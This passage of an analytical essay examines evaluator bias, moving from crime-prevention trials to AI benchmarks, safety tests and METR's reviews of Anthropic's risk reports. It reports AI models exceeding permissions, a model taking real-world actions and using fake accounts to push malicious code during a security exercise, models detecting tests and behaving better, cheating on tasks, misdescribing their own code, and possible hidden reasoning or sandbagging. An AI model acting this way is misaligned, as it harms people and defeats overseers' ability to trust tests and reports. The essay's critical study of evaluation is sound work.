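The contrary evidence closest to police technology is a 2012 meta-analysis of 42 evaluations of police strategies, such as patrolling crime hot spots and cracking down on street drug markets. Effects were no larger when evaluators had helped to design the strategy, monitored its delivery or solved problems along the way. The study found no support for the cynical view that evaluators' involvement biases results, and suggested that close involvement may be necessary to run a police experiment successfully.

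The result is a useful warning against treating every involved researcher as biased, but it doesn't favour the high-fidelity view either. If involved evaluators improved delivery, their studies should have shown larger effects. Perhaps neither influence matters much in policing, or 42 varied studies were too few to detect it. The study also measured practical involvement, not financial interest. An academic who helps a police force plan its patrols has less to lose from a bad result than a company with a contract to renew. (One of the study's three authors had also led at least two of the 42 evaluations, so it was not a disinterested test of involved evaluators.)

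Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. Independent evaluators may want to bring down a popular programme, or may expect a negative result to attract more attention. Evaluators who depend on a government agency for their next grant may feel pressure to find that its programme works. Sherman and Strang therefore want reviewers to check both developers and independent evaluators for bias for or against finding success.

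Their main example is their own work on restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet the people they have harmed. They designed or directed 12 randomised trials and compared reconvictions over two years:

| Trials | Who delivered | Who evaluated | Effect size (positive means fewer reconvictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (4) | Police, with Sherman and Strang closely involved | Sherman and Strang | 0.00 |
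| Britain (7) | Sherman and Strang's team | Independent team | 0.18 |
| Indianapolis (1) | Others, after Sherman's early help | Independent team | 0.20 |

(The British average is calculated from their published figures.) Here the developers reported the worst results, and they also looked for harm more thoroughly than the independent evaluators did. In Canberra they found that arrests of Aboriginal offenders assigned to conferences had more than quadrupled. None of the independent evaluators reported a similar check by race.

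This is a counterexample to the idea that developers always flatter their programmes, but Eisner had not claimed that they do. It is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the difference between Canberra and the other trials has borderline statistical significance, and the sites differed in their offenders, police leadership and how the courts used the conferences. Sherman and Strang considered themselves independent evaluators during most of the Canberra work, and they concede that a reviewer might not classify them as developers.

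The developers also had some influence on the British evaluation. After reading a draft, Sherman told the lead evaluator, Joanna Shapland, that counting how many offenders were reconvicted was biased against finding success. He recommended counting the number of reconvictions and pooling the seven trials. The added analysis showed 27% fewer reconvictions, which was statistically significant, although no single trial's result was. The suggestion was sensible because the number of offences matters to victims, but the developers made it after seeing a less favourable analysis.

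A stronger example of harm from pessimistic evaluation is a 1974 experiment in Kansas City, which varied police patrol levels in 15 beats. Sherman and Strang say that the evaluators found substantial differences in robbery but had too few beats for these to be statistically significant. The finding that patrols made no difference got enormous publicity, and in their view it misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 hot spots supported the opposite conclusion. The evaluators could have made this mistake without wanting patrols to fail, simply by treating a weak test as proof of no effect.

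Sherman and Strang's checklist for bias against success includes ignoring statistical power, publishing only unfavourable subgroups and delaying good results. Reviewers should also apply it to a vendor's critics, including academics such as the team behind Chicago's response-time map. Sherman and Strang doubt that anyone can measure such biases reliably. Published reports seldom describe how closely evaluators worked with a programme. According to The Hechinger Report, Wolf often had to contact researchers to find out who had paid.

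### From social programmes to AI systems

The figure of 1.7 comes from reading and maths programmes, so it would be a mistake to use it as a standard correction to AI vendors' claims. Dividing ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy by 1.7 gives 57%, which is meaningless because the dispute is over what counts as an error. The mechanisms behind the figure apply to AI better than the figure itself. New York's contract formula, which credited ShotSpotter for every alert, had much the same fault as a test written by a programme's developer. An error count that depends on customers' complaints misses failures, much as a review of published studies misses unfavourable results that were never published.

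The motives are probably stronger for AI products than for crime prevention programmes. Sherman and Strang objected that critics of developers treat them like drug companies, which depend on good results to survive, whereas most crime prevention programmes have no owner who earns money from them. AI vendors are much more like drug companies than like criminologists testing restorative justice. Sherman and Strang agreed that anyone with money at stake should disclose it.

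The high-fidelity view should explain less of the gap when the claim is only about detection or prediction, because every customer can run the same software, while a parenting course depends on who teaches it. Conditions still differ. A gunshot detector may do worse among tall buildings or with fewer microphones, and a vendor can choose favourable sites for its first trials, as the energy company did. When the claim is that a system reduces crime, delivery matters as much as in any social programme, because somebody has to act on the alerts and forecasts. Software also changes quickly, so an outsider who gets a worse result may have tested a different version.

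Safety claims could help separate the two explanations, bias and skill. When a developer reports a benefit, both raise the figure. When it tests its own model for dangerous abilities, skill should reveal more danger, because the developer knows best how to get the model to perform, while bias should lead it to report less. If outsiders with less access and time still find serious problems that the developer missed, greater skill cannot explain the developer's more reassuring result.

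## Outside tests of frontier AI models

A developer's test score for an AI model depends on the version of the model, the tasks, the software and prompts around the model, and how answers are graded. An outside evaluator may get a different score because at least one of these was different, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the developer made an error.

Developers keep adjusting a model until its release and often afterwards, so its versions differ. On 9 November, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. Users can also change how much a model reasons before it answers (its reasoning effort), which can affect the score as much as a new version would.

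### One model, many scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, checked beforehand that people could solve all of them. A model can play only through software called a harness, which passes it the state of the game and determines what it can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI means keeping the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressing long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

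| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. That figure is accurate, but it is the highest of the 12 results. Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score on the standard harness and almost none with the adapter, which suggests that the standard harness mostly measured how well the model performed after losing its earlier reasoning.

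GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, still showed the gap, scoring 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score needed a special setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to another of Mowshowitz's articles, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. If so, OpenAI's model is about two points ahead of Anthropic's with adapters but about nine points behind on the standard harness.

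ARC Prize's policy is to report the two kinds of result separately and label them. But its overview of results lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, and for GPT-6.2 that score is the 100%.

The two harnesses resulted from a dispute in which OpenAI was partly right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the test itself with its memory features on and announced that the model had beaten Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required the same setup for everyone, The Decoder reported.

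OpenAI's customers can switch on those features too, so the 7.8% score was a poor guide to the performance they would get. But a developer that picks the setup for its own model and compares the result with a rival's official score has chosen the measure in its own favour. ARC Prize eventually dealt with both problems by running the developer's preferred setup itself and publishing both scores. It also warns that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, so even a fair score of 100% would not measure how useful a model is.

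### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The trouble with SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, came from its tasks and its grader. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark consists of 500 problems that users or programmers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after human reviewers had tried to remove unfair tasks. AI developers regularly cited their scores on it when they launched new models.

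In February 2026 OpenAI announced, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), that it would no longer rely on the benchmark. Its staff had audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total. In at least 59.4% of those, OpenAI found, the tests rejected fixes that worked. The share of the whole benchmark with this fault is therefore at least

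0.276 × 0.594 = 16.4%, or about 82 of the 500 tasks.

If those tests rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so a better model had little room to score higher.

The other fault was contamination: the test problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. The projects are public, so their programmers' fixes are public too and can end up in that data. Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test, because a model that remembers the original fix may reproduce an arbitrary detail that the test requires. Since faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve the problems themselves and contamination raises the scores of models that remember the fixes, nobody can correct a score for both without knowing what each model memorised.

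Independent testers can't fix the benchmark's flaws by running it themselves. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new set of results because they were not self-reported by developers and every model had used the same harness. A shared harness removes one way for a developer to help its own model, but the tasks and tests had not changed. Epoch AI, which also runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "flawed". It uses only 484 of the tasks, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month may not be comparable.

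The faults seem to be real, even though a developer has something to gain from retiring a test on which progress has slowed. OpenAI was well placed to find them because it could see which tasks its models kept failing. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken as well.

### Chatbots' answers to voters

A chatbot adds instructions, web search and safety filters to an underlying model. A tester who accesses the model another way may test it without some of these. Anthropic raised this objection to a study of election information in autumn 2026.

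Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe tests of seven AI products on questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

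Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The nonprofit behind the study replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Both statements appear in McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

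The objection is reasonable in principle. People who ran a similar test in 2024 also used developer interfaces, and conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' web pages. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may have been" inactive, not that they would have corrected the answers. The safeguards would have had to prevent about 70% of Claude's errors to bring its error rate down to ChatGPT's. Anthropic could test their effect by putting the same questions through both interfaces with the safeguards on and off, and publishing the results. The nonprofit should also publish figures for its web comparison.

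The reply weakens the ranking more than it weakens the finding about Claude. If the testers reached some products through developer interfaces and others through web pages, the ranking partly reflects differences between interfaces. But wrong answers from the developer interface still matter because other companies build their own apps on it.

Error rates also depend on how refusals are counted. In the three states where the researchers asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish, 14% of the English questions and 32% of the Spanish ones got a refusal, an error message or no answer. A chatbot that declined every difficult question would have a low error rate but help few voters, so a fair comparison needs both the error rate and the refusal rate.

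### Programmers' own estimates

An accurate test of a product still can't show whether people get more done with it, and their own impressions may be badly wrong. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools.

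Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken 119 minutes with it but believed they had taken 80.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant, but METR thought the real gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them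 without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to measure.

AI has improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. The gap between the time programmers think AI saves them and the measured effect may well outlast the slowdown, although the slowdown study had only 16 participants. A programmer who finishes a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without it, so a company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them is collecting guesses.

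### What a clean safety result can mean

Good results are easier to interpret on capability tests than on safety tests. If a model solves a hard problem whose answer was not in its training data, it can solve such problems. Safety testers look for behaviour that the developer hopes is absent. If they don't find it, the model may be safe, but they may not have tried hard enough to draw the behaviour out, or the model may have detected the test and behaved better than usual.

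OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra includes results from a test that OpenAI built after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model will exceed its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

The 48% result makes the 0% result more convincing because the test provoked the behaviour in at least one model. But the two results cannot establish whether the newer model is better behaved or better at spotting tests. The 0% result also depends on how many trials the testers ran.

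A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, showed how much the number of runs can matter. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. If AISI had run the exercise only five times, it would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no actions outside the exercise.

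Safety testers often deliberately run models without active safeguards, the condition Anthropic complained about in the voting study. Voters want to know how the finished product behaves, but safety testers also want to know what the model would do if the safeguards failed or someone bypassed them. With the safeguards on, they might learn only that the filters worked during the test.

AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model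 that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary can do as much harm as one that doesn't care. A model's belief that it is being tested is therefore more of a reason to doubt good results than to discount bad ones.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. More runs of the same test would not settle this, because the models would do well under either explanation.

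### How often models suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

The figure means that testers can't assume the model believed the situation was real. They also have few runs for comparison, since only about 20 in 500 would show how the model behaved when it hadn't raised the possibility of a test. But the model could consider that possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that doing so changed its behavior, or that it would have done anything harmful if it had been sure nobody was testing it.

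To interpret the 96%, readers also need to know how often the same suspicion of being tested appears in ordinary use. If it appears in 96% of real tasks too, it does not distinguish tests from real work, and good behaviour in tests should carry over to real work. If that rate is 5%, testers are seeing the model almost entirely in a state that its users rarely encounter.

Anthropic's own measurements try to connect a model's awareness of being tested to its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript of a safety audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was linked to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should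 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is strong, because a transcript in which the model behaved well only because it suspected a test should not count as evidence of safety, whereas a choice to point out an unrealistic detail might be harmless.

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model in only some runs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt included an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53%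 with it.

Even the 34% may be too low as an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 would cheat on such a task if it believed the task was real, because the model may suspect a test without being told. Suppose it did so in half of the runs without the added line, and then cheated only 7% of the time. To produce the overall 34%, it must have cheated in 61% of the other runs:

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 61% = 34%

That would put it slightly above Fable 5.1's 57%, and the apparent improvement between the two versions would disappear. The half is only an assumption, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison used one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling of the prompt changes tried in an earlier post. The line may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Still, a developer could repeat the experiment across all its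 safety tests at modest cost compared with training the model.

Grading was also difficult here. On a wider set of tasks, peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own safety evidence, so the admission is credible. More realistic tests should help, because models can recognize a test from inconsistent data or tool responses. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where they are doing real work. Outsiders rarely see the monitoring records and rely largely on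 what developers choose to include in their risk reports.

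## Outside reviews of frontier developers' risk reports

A risk report lists the ways a developer's models could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely because the models can't do it, wouldn't try, or would be caught. Anthropic released its first in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The report covered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

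These reports often depend on thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk at which a company's safety policy promises action, such as adding safeguards. Setting thresholds in advance should stop anyone from deciding what counts as dangerous just before a launch, but the company writes them and can change them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a company sometimes has good reason to relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about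 to trigger it.

In a risk report, unlike in a sales claim, low figures favour the developer, whether they measure danger or the speed at which AI is improving. But developers also have some incentive to report fast progress, because it attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

### The first three reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how a reviewer with inside access works. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of the report, a critique by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier safety tests. METR then asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. In written follow-ups and interviews, METR asked, for example, about a "deceptive AI persona" that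 staff had seen in early versions of the model and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR broke Anthropic's case into 16 claims and judged the reasoning and evidence for each. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It also accepted the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft.

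METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal what it was doing on complex tasks, since it had to write out its reasoning to complete them. METR thought the model could have bad motives that worked more like instincts and never appeared in the written reasoning. Anthropic also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it was. METR rejected this because such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity. Neither point changed METR's conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

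This kind of review is good at finding gaps in an argument but less good at detecting false evidence, because the company supplies most of the documents and answers the questions. METR could compare one answer with another, but a developer determined to mislead it would probably have succeeded.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's own misaligned actions, meaning actions its developer would not want, was very low but not negligible. METR saw an unredacted version and other private material, and also had measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but had less confidence in Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal misaligned behaviour. The model's awareness of being tested might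 have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This public use is reasonable evidence about what the model can do, but weak evidence about rare failures. It also came after Anthropic decided to release the model, so a review that relied on it could not have informed that decision.

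The review of May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. In its 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

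The miscount can make staff appear unanimous when they aren't, and a unanimous answer is much more reassuring to read. Suppose 15 people say no in a survey and a sixteenth, who would have said yes, doesn't reply. Reporting 0 out of 16 instead of 0 out of 15 wrongly implies that all 16 said no. It barely changes the statistics, because the true share of staff who would say yes could be as high as about 17% with the first count and 18% with the second.

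METR said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. But it accepted the conclusion because its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of automated research supported it. It also criticised Anthropic for treating full automation as the only danger, when AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers. This became the main issue in the next report.

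Anthropic planned to correct the February report after seeing METR's comments. METR published one review of the original report and another that accounted for the planned changes, and recommended that people read the first. Without that review, readers would see only a report that Anthropic had already corrected in response to criticism, and would overestimate how careful the company had been.

### Less than a factor of two

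Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers its models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Two is the number in its safety policy. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

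1. The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to, say, faster growth in computing power.

Anthropic concluded that it had not reached this point. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident about this than before. One reason was that its best tests had saturated, meaning models already scored too close to the top for further improvement to show.

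Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that expressed more doubt than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

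METR was right about this. The public statement accurately described the central estimate, since 1.97 is below 2, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research finely enough to tell the two numbers apart. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index as about a month of progress at the current pace. On that scale, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about a quarter of a point over a year. By leaving out the sentence about plausibly exceeding two, Anthropic made the result look more clear-cut than it was.

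The company's policy also applies if it "expects" to pass a twofold speed-up. If its pace has nearly doubled and it thinks its next models will help even more, it should probably expect to pass that level soon. The public statement addressed only the speed-up so far.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast AI is improving, and rapid improvement can warn of danger before the models themselves are very dangerous.

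Anthropic changed its position at about the same time. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. With that wording, it could accept that it had crossed the threshold without accepting that its August statement was wrong. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation and did not see the unredacted evidence. She wrote that it looked to her as if the threshold had already been crossed.

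The August report did not always lean towards reassurance. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic could have left the rating unchanged if it had only wanted to look safe.

### METR's own estimate

METR also investigated the speed-up itself and published the results on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

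The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The calculation is

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before then.

The result depends on which models go into it and on how the index weighs hard and easy tasks:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
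|---|---|
| One leading indicator, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the past year. The 95% interval is too narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Even so, treating it as a range of likely values gives only about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone don't strongly favor 1.9 over a much lower figure.

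METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The baseline is also a problem, because if Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. Connecticut's speeding crackdown similarly looked more effective because it followed an exceptionally bad year. Scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more likely than a single jump, but they did not show how much of that change was recovery.

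Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who track only public launches would therefore see less of a speed-up. The August report describes one such model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A developer could quote the first comparison to show slow progress or the second to impress investors.

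METR's team based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result). Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which would mean they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, that leaves AI on its own responsible for an increase to

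1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old pace.

This would fall short of two, but the threshold as Cotra describes it applies to the overall pace, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

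Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra takes it more seriously, because she arrives at a similar number from the other direction. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

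0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Cotra puts the increase at two to three times, to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and only the researchers get faster, they must speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises this to about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work.

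The match between ten and 12 is less impressive than it looks. Cotra says a substantially higher or lower number is plausible, and the same method with slightly different assumptions could have given four, which would have been as good an answer. Still, her calculation shows that the poll and METR's estimate needn't contradict each other. A researcher can spend an afternoon setting up an experiment that once took days to set up, and still have to wait for the computers to run it.

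### Evidence the public cannot see

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, according to Cotra, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

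Anthropic's reason is serious. If it has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could accelerate the race that the threshold is supposed to warn about, and the company could lose its lead. But this reason will get stronger as the methods improve, so the public is likely to see less of the evidence as it becomes more important. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

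The 2025 pilot was very different. Anthropic (2025) removed text from its report that would help people misuse its models, or that was commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing. METR judged the redactions small and, on balance, justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of the only redactions that affected METR's conclusions, which concerned differences between models. In November 2026, METR could at least list in a table which important evidence it had and had not been able to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they would not if Anthropic had also kept the redactions secret.

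AP (2026) called METR an independent monitoring group, and it was independent here in several respects. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. But METR worked from records that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decided what evidence the public would see. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It had more freedom than the consultants who audited ShotSpotter's error reports, because it chose its own questions and published a conclusion that the company had not reached in public. METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to get the same access again, although its published criticisms suggest that this has not made it hold back.

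The terms of a review can vary even between the same two organisations. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

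The reviews also arrive late. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July sixteen weeks after that date. If Anthropic really was advancing at twice its old pace, it had by then made progress that would once have taken more than seven months, and had probably already surpassed the models in the review.

### A filter gap that Anthropic found late

Anthropic itself disclosed the most concrete failure in the August report. For eleven months, filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons had not been running on some of its traffic. The Next Web puts the number of unfiltered chats, all with contractors, at 133 million, which averages about 400,000 a day.

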